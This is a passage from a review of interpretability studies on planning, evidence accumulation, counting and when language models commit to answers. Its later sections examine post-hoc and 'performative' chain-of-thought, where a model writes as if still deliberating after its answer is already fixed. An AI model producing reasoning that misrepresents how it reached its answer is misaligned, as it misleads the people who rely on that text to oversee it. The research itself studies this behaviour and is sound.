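The study set out to replicate the Haiku result in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one Gemma prompt, the third line ends in "about" and the fourth stops just before its rhyme, at "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for "-out" rhymes and injected a feature for "around" at each token in turn. The probability of "around" was about 0.00000005 when he intervened at any token except the last, where it reached 0.457.

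This resembles the Haiku result, but the effective token was the last one in the prompt, not the line break. According to the corrected version, the line break has no causal role in these models. The model predicts the next word at the last token, and here the next word is the rhyme. Jacopin had also chosen the features for how closely their output matched particular words. So the experiment shows that such a feature can promote its word immediately, but not that the model had planned the word in advance.

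The effect was also uneven. In 70% of Gemma's 136 tests, the injected word's probability was highest at the last token, but it reached 0.1 in only 9 tests. The 70% for Haiku is instead how often the injected word ended the line.

Jacopin also reports that six other methods failed to detect planning, including steering with average differences and patching the residual stream. None made the target word the model's top prediction. But the successful transcoder test counted any rise in the word's probability as a success, and it removed the old rhyme before adding the new one. Jacopin cites both differences as reasons for the failures. Maar and colleagues changed rhymes in all 23 of their models with simple steering at the end of the first line. The corrected paper limits its claim to the six methods as tested.

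Head 21.5 is the main candidate for carrying Gemma's plan to the output. During the intervention, its attention to the planning position fell from 0.316 to 0.270, while head 20.6's rose from 0.107 to 0.134. Jacopin interprets this as head 21.5 releasing the old rhyme and head 20.6 picking up the new one. However, the measurements come from a single prompt, and injecting the new word without suppressing the old rhyme changed head 21.5's attention by only 0.0035. A change in attention doesn't show that the output depends on the head. Maar and colleagues' patching is better evidence for the two heads in the larger Gemma.

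#### Does commitment need more than 16 layers?

Using the logit lens, Jacopin saw rhyming words appear at layer 14 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and persist to the output. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, they appeared around layers 11 to 14 and then faded. Jacopin proposes that a model can search for a rhyme within 16 layers but needs more to commit to one.

The main causal test skipped groups of layers in Gemma while the model completed ten couplets. Without layers 22–25, Gemma rhymed on none of them. But the intact model rhymed on only two, so the difference is too small to show that these layers are necessary. Skipping only layers 24 and 25 raised the number of rhymed couplets to eight. The two models also differ in their training data and design, and Jacopin now calls the depth threshold a hypothesis.

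The paper's other main experiment conflicts with a general threshold of this kind, because it reports irrevocable commitment to remembered facts in the 16-layer Llama. Jacopin replaced the activity at the tokens naming a subject with activity for a different subject. This changed 22.5% of predictions when done in the first four layers and none of 596 when done in the last four. But by the last layers, attention may already have copied the fact to the end of the prompt. Replacing the activity at the subject tokens would then have no effect, even if the model could still revise its answer.

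#### Testing the word "irrevocable"

Jacopin tested more directly whether a decision could be reversed, using one Gemma prompt. Jacopin first made "around" the favoured word by injecting its feature from layer 22 onwards, then added a feature for "back" in layers 23–25 at up to twice the strength. The last column in the table converts the reported probabilities into margins by taking the natural logarithm of their ratio.

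| Strength of "back" | Probability of "around" | Probability of "back" | Margin for "around" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.457 | 0.0000000008 | 20.2 |
| 5 | 0.472 | 0.0000000098 | 17.7 |
| 10 | 0.486 | 0.00000012 | 15.2 |
| 15 | 0.499 | 0.0000013 | 12.9 |
| 20 | 0.509 | 0.000014 | 10.5 |

The margins suggest that the commitment can be reversed, although Jacopin concludes that it is irrevocable because "around" became slightly more probable and "back" stayed negligible. The lead of "around" over "back" shrank by about 2.4 with each increase of 5 in strength, with no sign of slowing. If this continued, "back" would overtake "around" at a strength of about 42, though so strong an intervention might disrupt the model in other ways.

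The experiment also kept injecting "around" during the correction, which renewed the choice that the correction was meant to reverse. A fairer test would stop the injection and see whether the preference survived. Jacopin cites the unchanged attention of head 21.5 as evidence of commitment, but a correction that starts at layer 23 cannot affect a head in layer 21. The study shows that an injected preference can withstand one late correction of limited strength, but not that the model is unable to revise it.

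### Planning a route in Sokoban

Some networks can revise a plan before acting on it. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto goal squares but can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the game from rewards, without a built-in model of what each move does. The network is recurrent, meaning it repeatedly updates an internal state using the same weights.

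Bush and colleagues used probes to find plans in the network's internal state and watched them form. Changing these plans directly changed the network's behaviour. The plans emerged in training at the same time as the network began to benefit from extra computation. The network's planning process resembles a search from both ends at once.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a network of this kind. The network's internal state consists of grids called channels, and some of these, called path channels, store future moves. Small sets of weights called kernels connect the path channels and encode how each move changes a position, so activity for a push to the right can extend the route one square to the right. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals.

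This invented board, which has walls all around it, shows the idea.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | | | | | |
| **b** | | | | | |
| **c** | | box | | wall | goal |
| **d** | | wall | | | |

The direct route to the goal runs into the wall at c4. The player has to push the box right to c3, up to b3, right to b5 and down to the goal. A simplified version of the network's updates would look like this:

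| Update | Route forwards from the box | Route backwards from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right from c2 | Down from b5 |
| 2 | Right from c2, right from c3 | Right from b4, down from b5 |
| 3 | Right from c2 (the wall cancels "right from c3") | Right from b3, right from b4, down from b5 |
| 4 | Right from c2, up from c3 | Right from b3, right from b4, down from b5 |

At the third update, the network drops the blocked branch. Obstacles put negative values into the path channels, and the kernels carry these values back along the route. This weakens the last few moves and lets an alternative emerge. At the fourth update, the push up from c3 completes the plan by taking the box to b3, where the route from the goal begins.

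Taufeeque and colleagues describe this pruning as a form of backtracking. The network can revise a choice by replacing part of the route it holds. The negative value comes from the obstacle, so pruning doesn't require one route to suppress another.

Repeated updates make this kind of revision possible because information about an obstacle found late can still reach the start of the route. A transformer runs each layer only once per token, and later layers can't send information back to earlier ones. It can revise its plan at the next token, but not the words it has already written.

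## Adding up a stream of evidence

A recurrent network like the ones that play Sokoban could also use its internal state to accumulate evidence. Tasks that deliver the evidence in pieces can show whether it does.

### An agent that watches moving dots

*Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (Wispinski, Stone and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on a task that neuroscientists often give to monkeys. The agent watches a video of seven dots. On each frame, each dot moves in the trial's direction (left or right) with a probability called the coherence, and otherwise jumps to a random place. At each time step, the agent can answer "left" or "right", or wait, and it earns a reward for a correct answer.

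The network has an early stage that extracts motion from the latest frames, followed by 128 recurrent units. Ten trained agents were right on 93.3% of trials on average. A comparison program that was given the exact motion to detect and added it up without loss scored 80.3% with one time step and 89.1% with three. Agents that placed more value on later rewards waited longer and were more accurate, which is the trade-off the drift-diffusion model predicts.

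In the early stage, 75% of units tracked the motion on the screen at that moment. In 72.9% of the recurrent units, activity built up at a rate related to the motion's coherence. The researchers measured this change only up to the first full step of motion, so the second figure doesn't show that the units kept adding evidence after that. Recordings of example units show the gradual build-up more directly.

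Some recurrent units seemed to reach a threshold just before the agent answered, and this threshold fell as the trial went on. An agent with a falling threshold accepts weaker evidence the longer it has waited. This is sensible if rewards lose value with delay, and if a small total of evidence after a long wait suggests the trial is hard.

A classifier could read the leading choice from the recurrent units before the agent answered, but the choice sometimes reversed after that. Reversals were more common on hard trials, and more of them went from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

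Wispinski and colleagues also trained agents with an ordinary layer in place of the recurrent one. These agents learned faster, also beat 80.3%, and showed similar patterns of accuracy and response time. But their activity did not build up before an answer. It jumped on the last time step, which suggests that they waited for a single extreme sample. An invented trial shows the difference, if both kinds of agent answer "right" at a threshold of 1.5:

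| Time step | New evidence for "right" | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | +0.6 | 1.1 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| 4 | +0.7 | 1.6 |
| 5 | +1.6 | 3.2 |

The accumulating agent answers at step 4, and the other agent waits until step 5. If the first piece of evidence were −0.5 instead, the accumulating agent's total would be only 0.6 at step 4, so it would also wait until step 5. The other agent would still answer at step 5.

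Good performance on noisy evidence therefore doesn't prove that an agent accumulates evidence. Noise during training also mattered, because agents trained only on perfectly coherent dots averaged about 80%, no better than using one time step. There is good evidence that the recurrent agents accumulate, but it comes from recordings and comparisons between agents. A stronger test would change the units' activity partway through a trial and check whether the agent's answer changes accordingly.

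### Measuring how much each item counts

Researchers can test language models on a similar task with text. In *Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026), a model sees one letter per conversational turn and has to say which of two target letters appeared more often. To measure how much each letter affects the answer, the researchers estimate an integration kernel, which is a list of weights with one for each position in the sequence:

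y = b + Σ w(i) · x(i)

Here y is the final margin between the two target letters, and b is any constant preference for one of them. The value x(i) is +1 if the letter at position i is A, −1 if it is B, and 0 if it is neither. The weight w(i) is how far an A at position i moves the margin towards A. With perfect counting, every position has the same weight.

In this made-up example, three models receive sequences of five letters. The first weights all positions equally, at 1. The second weights early letters more heavily, at 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the third uses the same weights in reverse. A positive margin favours A.

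| Sequence | Equal weights | Early letters count more | Late letters count more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A A B B | +1 | +4 | −2 |
| B B A A A | +1 | −2 | +4 |
| A B A B A | +1 | +1 | +1 |

A is the right answer every time. The second and third models each get one sequence wrong, and the last sequence can't distinguish the three models. To find the weight of the fifth letter, we can change it from B to A in the first sequence. The margin rises by 2 in the first model, by 0 in the second and by 4 in the third, which is twice the weight in each case. Xue and colleagues estimated the weights statistically, by fitting them to a model's margins on up to 200 random sequences per condition.

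### Direct answers favour the last letters

The researchers tested seven models with 4 to 276 billion parameters, though none used more than 12 billion for any one token. Most sequences had 40 letters, and in the standard condition one target appeared 22 times and the other 18. They inserted the reply "WAIT" after every letter except the last, so each model saw the whole sequence. The model then either answered immediately or reasoned in writing first.

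Without reasoning, the models did about as badly as uninformed guessing. They did worse on longer sequences, even though the difference between the two counts was larger. Their kernels had a small peak at the first letter, low weights through the middle and a steep rise at the end. With reasoning, the models did better and the weights became almost equal. Both conditions used the same sequences and the same conversation up to the last letter, so the change must have come from what happened after it. (Some models also used different sampling settings when reasoning, which complicates the comparison a little.)

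Attention recordings from four of the models help explain this. With or without reasoning, when the models answered, their attention to the original letters was concentrated on the first and last ones, so reasoning did not equalize the letters' weights by spreading attention evenly at that point. In selected examples, the model's attention moved through the letters in order as it wrote out its counts, and at the end it attended to those written counts. The number of reasoning tokens also grew much more with the length of the sequence than with the closeness of the two totals, as we'd expect if the model was counting the letters again.

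Xue and colleagues proposed altering the written counts to test whether the answer depends on them, but did not run this test. They also did not check whether the models' internal activity already contained a running count before the reasoning began.

Practice didn't improve the models' direct answers. When models played ten games in one conversation and learned after each whether they had been right, they became more confident but gave less probability to the correct letter. They also put more weight on the last letter.

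A kernel isn't enough to identify the mechanism that produced its weights. Suppose a model keeps a running total that loses 20% of its value with each new letter. The weights for five letters, from first to last, would be 0.41, 0.51, 0.64, 0.80 and 1.00. Another model would have the same kernel if it kept no total and instead attended to the five letters in those proportions when it answered.

### Forgetful and stubborn models

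The bias is not always towards recent evidence. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), people and models tried to find which of four buttons showed red 90% of the time. The other three showed red half the time. Players pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds before giving their answer.

Reds and greens differ in strength as evidence in this task. A red from button C multiplies the odds that C is the biased button, rather than any particular other button, by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. A green multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. One green therefore outweighs two reds, and a player who only counted reds would often be wrong.

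Guiomar and colleagues fitted each player's choices with a memory parameter, β. If β is zero, every update to the player's belief keeps its full weight. If β is positive, the player is forgetful, and an update from k rounds ago has weight exp(−βk). If β is negative, the player is stubborn, and the update in round u has weight exp(β(u − 1)). With β = 0.5 and five rounds, the first update has weight 0.14 and the last has weight 1. With β = −0.5, these weights are reversed.

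The best players had values of β near zero. Weaker models were often strongly forgetful or stubborn, although β is hard to estimate for a model that chooses almost at random. Extended reasoning moved β closer to zero, much as it flattened the kernels in the letter task. In the eight models tested at both levels of reasoning, extended reasoning reduced the loss from poor final choices by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from pressing uninformative buttons by only 3.0. Reasoning seems to help models combine evidence more than it helps them decide what to collect.

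The researchers also recorded the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B. In one game, the evidence switched from favouring C to favouring A around round 11. With high reasoning effort, the model's activity moved away from its usual pattern for C in round 12 and settled on the pattern for A by round 14. With low effort, it stayed near the pattern for C throughout. This matches the fitted values of β, but it is only one game, and the researchers didn't intervene on the activity. They recorded it from the last few tokens of the model's reasoning in each round, so it may reflect a choice that the model had just written down.

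### Examples in the prompt as evidence

Evidence can also come as examples of how to behave. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts with up to 128 questions about whether it would say a certain statement, all answered to fit one persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same way. In some runs, they also steered the model along a direction for that persona.

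They treat both interventions as changing the model's belief that it should act as the persona. The odds o are the probability of a persona-matching answer divided by the probability of the opposite answer, and

log o = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples and m is the steering strength. The constant b is the model's initial leaning, while a and γ measure how strongly steering and examples affect it. If α were zero, every example would add the same amount, as independent evidence should. With α between 0 and 1, each new example adds less than the one before.

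Suppose b is −4, a and γ are 1, and α is 0.5.

| Examples | Log-odds without steering | Probability | Log-odds with m = 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | −3 | 5% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | −1 | 27% |
| 9 | −1 | 27% | 0 | 50% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | +1 | 73% |
| 36 | +2 | 88% | +3 | 95% |

Steering always adds 1 to the log-odds, but it adds 3 percentage points with no examples and 23 with nine. Behaviour can therefore change abruptly even though the log-odds change smoothly. The persona overtakes the default behaviour when log o reaches zero, which happens at

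N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

or 16 examples without steering and 9 with it.

The equation fits very well, but only for moderate steering. Across five personas, its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, and its predictions of the crossover point had a correlation of 0.97. In some other models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

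But the equation describes the model's average output and uses only the number of examples. All the examples supported the same persona, so the main experiments don't show whether order matters or whether a contrary example would subtract from the total. The good fit also doesn't show that the model updates a stored belief as it reads each example, since a model that combined all the examples only at the end could produce the same log-odds.

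### Why a transformer may not keep a running total

A transformer can't easily update a total one item at a time. It would have to read the old total at one position, add the new item and store the result at the next position. Attention in any layer can read only what earlier layers have produced, so each update must happen at least one layer after the previous one. A 36-layer model could make at most about 36 updates in a row, which is too few for 40 letters. It can count longer sequences by combining many items at once, but then it may be counting again from the start at each position. A probe that finds a running count at every item therefore doesn't show that the model got it by adding one each time.

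Writing out intermediate results removes this limit. Once a model has written "12", it can read that number in the first layer at the next token and continue from there.

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, found signs of both methods when they asked models to count records scattered through a long text. When Qwen3-8B answered directly, a group of attention heads attended to many of the records at once. Ablating 32 of these heads changed the count by an average of 54.5% of the true number, compared with 4.0% for random heads in the same layers. When the model reasoned first, it attended to the records one after another. A simple classifier identified how many records the model had listed so far with 98% accuracy, compared with 46% for the records in the prompt when the model answered directly. The researchers also intervened on the models' activity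 and conclude that the reasoning maintains and updates an internal counter even when the model doesn't number the records.

Reasoning helps less when the model can't tell the items apart. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked models to count long strings of identical items. In 77 comparisons of the same model with and without reasoning, the median change in how far it could count was zero. They suggest that a partial count helps little if the model can't find where in the string that count ended. In the letter task, by contrast, every letter came with its step number.

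### Stored total or fresh recount?

Patching can test whether an answer depends on a stored total, by making the total disagree with the items partway through the sequence.

Suppose A leads by 4 in the first ten letters, and B leads by 2 in the next ten. The model may have stored A's lead at the line break after the tenth letter. Before the model reads the next ten letters, the researcher replaces the activity at either the first ten letters or the line break with activity from a sequence in which B led by 4.

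| Change after ten letters | Result if the model uses the stored total | Result if it recounts |
|---|---|---|
| None | A by 2 | A by 2 |
| Replace the letters, keep the total | A by 2 | B by 6 |
| Replace the total, keep the letters | B by 6 | A by 2 |

No published study seems to have run the first of these replacements on a language model. Dai and Fan came close to running the second. In six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, they replaced the activity at the last few items of a string with activity from a string of a different length. The models carried the other string's count forward, even though the earlier items were still available to recount. This is the best evidence so far that a transformer can use a stored count.

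The replaced activity might have encoded the model's position in the text rather than the count itself. A string of identical items gets longer as the count goes up, so the model could have worked out the count from its position. The same kind of replacement also worked when the models were tracking objects, which is harder to explain by position alone.

Shan and colleagues tried a narrower change, steering the activity at the last record along a direction that tracked the running count. This did not reliably move the answer up or down. The model may not use a total stored there, but they tested only ten prompts per model, and a single direction may not capture how the model stores the count. Dai and Fan got a similar result when they edited one direction at the final token. When they shifted the count direction across all the item positions in the middle layers, however, the answer changed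 in three of the six models.

Replacing whole activations has the opposite problem, since it can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the count. *Repetition, Not Length* (2026), a study of models that generate speech, found that swapping in activity from an unrelated item changed the output count 1.34 times as much as swapping in activity from an item with a different count. A replacement experiment therefore needs a control in which the new activity comes from a different sequence with the same total. The letter task would suit this because A's lead can go up or down without changing the sequence's length.

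## When written reasoning stops changing the answer

In the letter-counting task, written reasoning changed which letters influenced the answer. On other questions, a model may write hundreds of words and then give the answer it would have given without them. Several studies from 2026 look for the point at which written reasoning, also called chain of thought, stops affecting the answer, and some place it before the first word of the reasoning.

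The point at which written reasoning stops changing a model's answer affects how far people can trust the reasoning as a record of how the model reached that answer. These studies mostly test whether the answer is readable or has stopped changing, and few of their experiments test whether it has become resistant to change.

### An answer before the first word

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave yes-or-no questions to five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. One question asked whether "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is a plausible sentence about sport. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". They trained a linear probe on the activity at the final colon to predict the answer the model would give after reasoning.

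They scored the probe by AUC. This is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen question that the model will answer "yes" above one that it will answer "no", so guessing scores 0.5. Here are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
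| Judging sports sentences | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The other models showed a similar pattern. Across all five, the probe's AUC was at least 0.98 on the first two tasks, 0.81 to 0.96 on sports and 0.69 to 0.88 on logic. The probe did worst on the task where reasoning generally helped most, which makes sense if the models work out those answers while writing.

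The near-perfect scores also show that the probe predicts the model's own answer, including its mistakes. Gemma 2 9B got about 12% of the anachronism questions wrong, so a probe that detected only the correct answer would mispredict the model's answer on those questions and score about 0.88.

To test whether the models needed their reasoning, Cox and colleagues replaced it in 50 correctly answered examples for each model and task. Replacing it with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted reasoning that contained a mistake pointing to the opposite answer, more than half of the answers on the anachronism task changed in every model. On this task, the answer can be read before the reasoning begins and usually stays the same without it, but contrary reasoning can still change it. The researchers call this a "pre-committed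 answer" and treat whether it can be overridden as a separate question.

They also steered the models along the probe's direction at every token after the prompt. In every model and task, this changed more answers than steering along random perpendicular directions of the same length. Steering along random directions also changed many answers, generally levelling off at around half, which is the rate we would expect if strong steering disrupted a model so badly that it guessed. The gap between the two kinds of steering was widest in the largest Gemma and Qwen models, because random directions affected them less.

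When steering produced a wrong answer, the model sometimes invented a premise to support it, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. At other times it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Cox and colleagues argue that the invented premises show steering had not simply broken the model's ability to reason, and that the unsupported conclusions show steering did not work only by changing the text of the reasoning.

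Both arguments are reasonable, but the steering also acted on the answer's tokens, so it could have changed the answer there, whatever the model had represented before it started reasoning. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer. They also tested one model trained specifically to reason. Probes had some success on that model, but steering changed few of its answers.

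### Measuring the preference at every token

In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's preference while it wrote. They asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to fill in a template with two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and a verdict of "yes" or "no".

At each token, the researchers calculate how probable each verdict would be if the model wrote it next. The log-probability of a phrase y is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

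S(y) = Σ log p(y(t) | text so far, earlier tokens of y)

If several phrases count as the same verdict, they add the probabilities before taking the logarithm. The score is then

δ = S(yes) − S(no)

This is a margin between whole phrases instead of single tokens. A score of 2 means "yes" has 88% of the two verdicts' combined probability.

Answer onset is the first token at which a simple program can read the verdict from the text. Commitment time is the first token before onset at which the leading verdict matches the final one, the score has an absolute value of at least 2, and the leading verdict doesn't change again before onset. The lead is the number of tokens from commitment time to onset.

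In this invented run, the four numbers are 7, 4, 9 and 6. The table shows selected tokens, and "yes" stays ahead from token 24 onwards.

| Token | Latest text | δ | Leading verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | First sum: 11 | −2.4 | No |
| 17 | Second sum: 15 | −0.6 | No |
| 24 | Total: 11 + 15 = | +0.9 | Yes |
| 26 | 26 | +3.1 | Yes |
| 30 | Parity: | +1.7 | Yes |
| 31 | even | +8.5 | Yes |
| 36 | Verdict: yes | | |

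The commitment time is token 26 and the onset is token 36, so the lead is 10 tokens. At token 8 the score is large enough but favours the wrong verdict, and at token 24 it is still too small. The dip at token 30 doesn't matter because "yes" remains ahead.

Zhang and colleagues measured the lead in 352 runs under four conditions. They then repeated the experiment with stricter templates so that the program could read every verdict reliably.

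| Task | Mean onset, original templates | Mean lead, original templates | Mean lead, stricter templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 43.1 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Same, reworded | 53.8 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Same, answered "affirmative" or "negative" | 41.3 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Is a + b greater than c + d? | 36.6 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

The lead was positive in every condition and stayed positive when the researchers raised the threshold from 2 to 8. They measured the model's preference for its own answer, whether or not that answer was correct. In the original comparison task, the model settled on a wrong verdict in eight runs, on average 18.6 tokens before stating it.

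However, a lead of 17 tokens doesn't mean that the model settled on an answer before its text revealed it. In the invented run, a reader can work out the verdict as soon as the total appears, 10 tokens before onset. The template then states "even" before the verdict, but the program doesn't count that as an answer. The median lead on the first task was also 10 tokens, so many of the real leads may cover only text written after the answer was obvious. The still shorter leads with the stricter templates would fit this explanation. The comparison task is better evidence of an early preference, because its average lead covered most of the text before the verdict.

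#### Why replaying a run proves nothing

Stopping the model partway and letting it continue would not show when it settled on an answer, because the program in these experiments always picked the most probable token. If it restarts from token 10, it picks the same token 11 as before, then the same token 12, and so on to the same verdict. The result would suggest that the model had decided before writing anything, even if its preference changed several times along the way.

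The score avoids this problem because it compares the two verdicts at each token without letting the model write the steps in between. In the original parity task, the leading verdict changed an average of 4.3 times before onset. A replay would have missed all these changes.

#### Why shifting the score didn't change the answer

Zhang and colleagues estimated the score accurately from the model's internal activity, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 for the three parity conditions. They then steered the activity along a direction associated with the score. At the highest strength, the score moved the intended way in 68% of cases, but the average shift was only 0.115. The score's average magnitude before steering was about 2.58, so the shift covered less than 5% of the distance needed to change the leading verdict. The leading verdict changed in 1.6% of cases, and steering changed no final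 answers in a small test on complete replies.

A push this weak can't show that the model had committed, or that it uses this direction to choose its verdict. The direction may mostly reflect the preference, and the model can also recalculate the answer from the sums it has written. Stronger interventions before and after the commitment time remain future work.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Another method, forced answering, makes the model answer before it has finished reasoning. Researchers cut off the reasoning, add the marker that normally ends it, and start the answer with words such as "Therefore, the final answer is". The model then completes the answer.

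Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this after every sentence of reasoning in GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B. The questions covered competition mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. If p(i) is the model's confidence after sentence i, the "commitment boundary" is the sentence with the largest rise:

i* = the i that maximises p(i) − p(i−1)

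If the confidence after successive sentences is 0.10, 0.15, 0.12, 0.85 and 0.90, the boundary is the fourth sentence.

The data suggest a sharp transition, although this definition doesn't guarantee one, because every piece of reasoning has a largest rise. On mathematics problems in GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. After the boundary, confidence in all the models stayed above the midpoint between its level without reasoning and its final level.

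The answer stabilised after 13–23% of the reasoning tokens in Gemma and 43–68% in GPT-OSS, depending on the task. In the most extreme case, 87% of the reasoning came after that point. Before it, some traces (complete pieces of reasoning) contained confident guesses that the model later revised. On mathematics problems in GPT-OSS, traces with such guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer.

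Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. To test this, they changed some numbers in GPT-OSS's reasoning on hard mathematics problems by up to 5 in either direction. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed numbers there. In the other, they kept all the text and changed only numbers after the boundary.

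| Share of numbers altered | Answer kept when the changes came before the boundary | Answer kept when they came after |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Text before the boundary clearly mattered more, but the comparison favours this result. The model could still read the intact reasoning that had produced the answer when the researchers altered the later text, whereas it had no correct version to use when they altered the earlier text. Even with the earlier reasoning intact, altering half of the later numbers changed 28% of answers. The model therefore still reads the later text, which may normally leave the answer unchanged because the two agree.

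Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, also forced Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models to answer after each sentence. They ignored changes that soon reversed. In Qwen3-4B, reasoning changed the answer on only 32% of questions, and when it did, the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change.

The average combines very different tasks. The choice of tool for a request almost never changed, but answers to mathematics problems changed about three quarters of the time. The study may have missed some changes in mathematics because it compared only the first token of each answer. Scalena and colleagues found that 49 and 420 begin with the same token in Qwen3-14B, and they discarded traces in which different answers shared a first token.

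### Performative reasoning

Researchers call a model's reasoning performative when the model already strongly favours an answer but keeps writing as though it were still working it out. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. They tested the models on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains difficult graduate-level science questions.

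The researchers predicted each model's final answer from partial reasoning in three ways. They used a probe on the model's internal activity, forced the model to answer at that point, and had another language model read the text so far and output the answer it indicated, or "N/A" if it didn't indicate one. Linear probes on single tokens performed near chance, so the researchers used an attention probe, which learns to combine activity from many tokens and give more weight to the informative ones.

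On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the start, long before the text indicated it. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started much lower and improved gradually. To summarise the difference, Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe and the text reader improved during the reasoning. If the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 98% while the reader's rises from 20% to 98%, the slopes are 0.18 and 0.78, a difference of 0.60. A difference near zero means both improve at about the same rate.

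| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

One MMLU-Redux question was about the meaning of "New World Order". From the start, the probe gave more than 90% probability to the answer DeepSeek-R1 eventually chose. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

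The gap between the probe and the reader does not by itself show that the model was hiding anything. The reader was told to report an answer only if the text indicated one, whereas the probe always had to choose. Also, someone who knew the subject could predict the answer to an easy question before seeing any reasoning.

Some of the hesitation in the text seems genuine. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations occurred at a rate of 0.020 per step in these traces, compared with 0.045 in the others. But whether such moments tended to come before or after changes in the probe's reading depended on the model, the benchmark and the settings of the analysis.

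In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared when the correct answer became detectable inside a model with when the model's text stated it, using nine smaller models and seven benchmarks. At each step, they used the logit lens to check whether the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3, and separately checked whether the text had stated that answer. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps. The most common mismatches, 58.0% of those detected, were steps where the logit-lens reading hardly changed. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy almost unchanged, which is good evidence that much of it was unnecessary.

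The agreement figure is harder to interpret because it counts a step as agreement even when neither the lens nor the text has reached the answer. The lens also tracks only the correct answer, so a model that has firmly settled on a wrong one looks undecided.

### Does the model or the task matter more?

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the boundary's position depends mainly on the model family and less on task difficulty. By contrast, Boppana and colleagues found that reasoning was much more performative on easier questions. Li and colleagues also found larger differences between benchmarks than between models.

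These studies measure different things. Scalena and colleagues measure the boundary as a share of the whole trace, so its position depends heavily on how much a model writes after reaching its answer. If two models both reach their answers after 200 tokens, but one stops at 300 and the other at 1,000, their boundaries are at 67% and 20%. Boppana and colleagues measure how much of the answer is readable before the text reveals it, which depends on whether the model needed to reason at all.

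The choice of questions widens this difference. Scalena and colleagues excluded every trace in which the model was already correct without reasoning or gained little confidence from it. Boppana and colleagues kept such questions, which probably account for much of the performative reasoning on MMLU-Redux. Without them, much of the contrast between easy and hard tasks would disappear. Scalena and colleagues also used no benchmark that mostly tests factual recall.

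Neither factor alone explains the results. On GPQA-Diamond, Boppana and colleagues' measure was 0.012 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Li and colleagues found agreement of about 0.9 in four models but between 0.13 and 0.25 in the other five. Difficulty also depends on the model. On the same MMLU-Redux questions, the probe started near chance in a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and was far more accurate in the full model.

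Datta and colleagues' results help reconcile the two findings because they separate whether an answer changes from how much text follows the last change. Across six combinations of model and reasoning setting, the answer never changed on 59–73% of multiple-choice questions but only 13–38% of mathematics problems, so the task had a large effect on whether reasoning changed the answer. In mathematics traces where the answer did change, 28–70% of the text came after the last change, depending on the model and setting.

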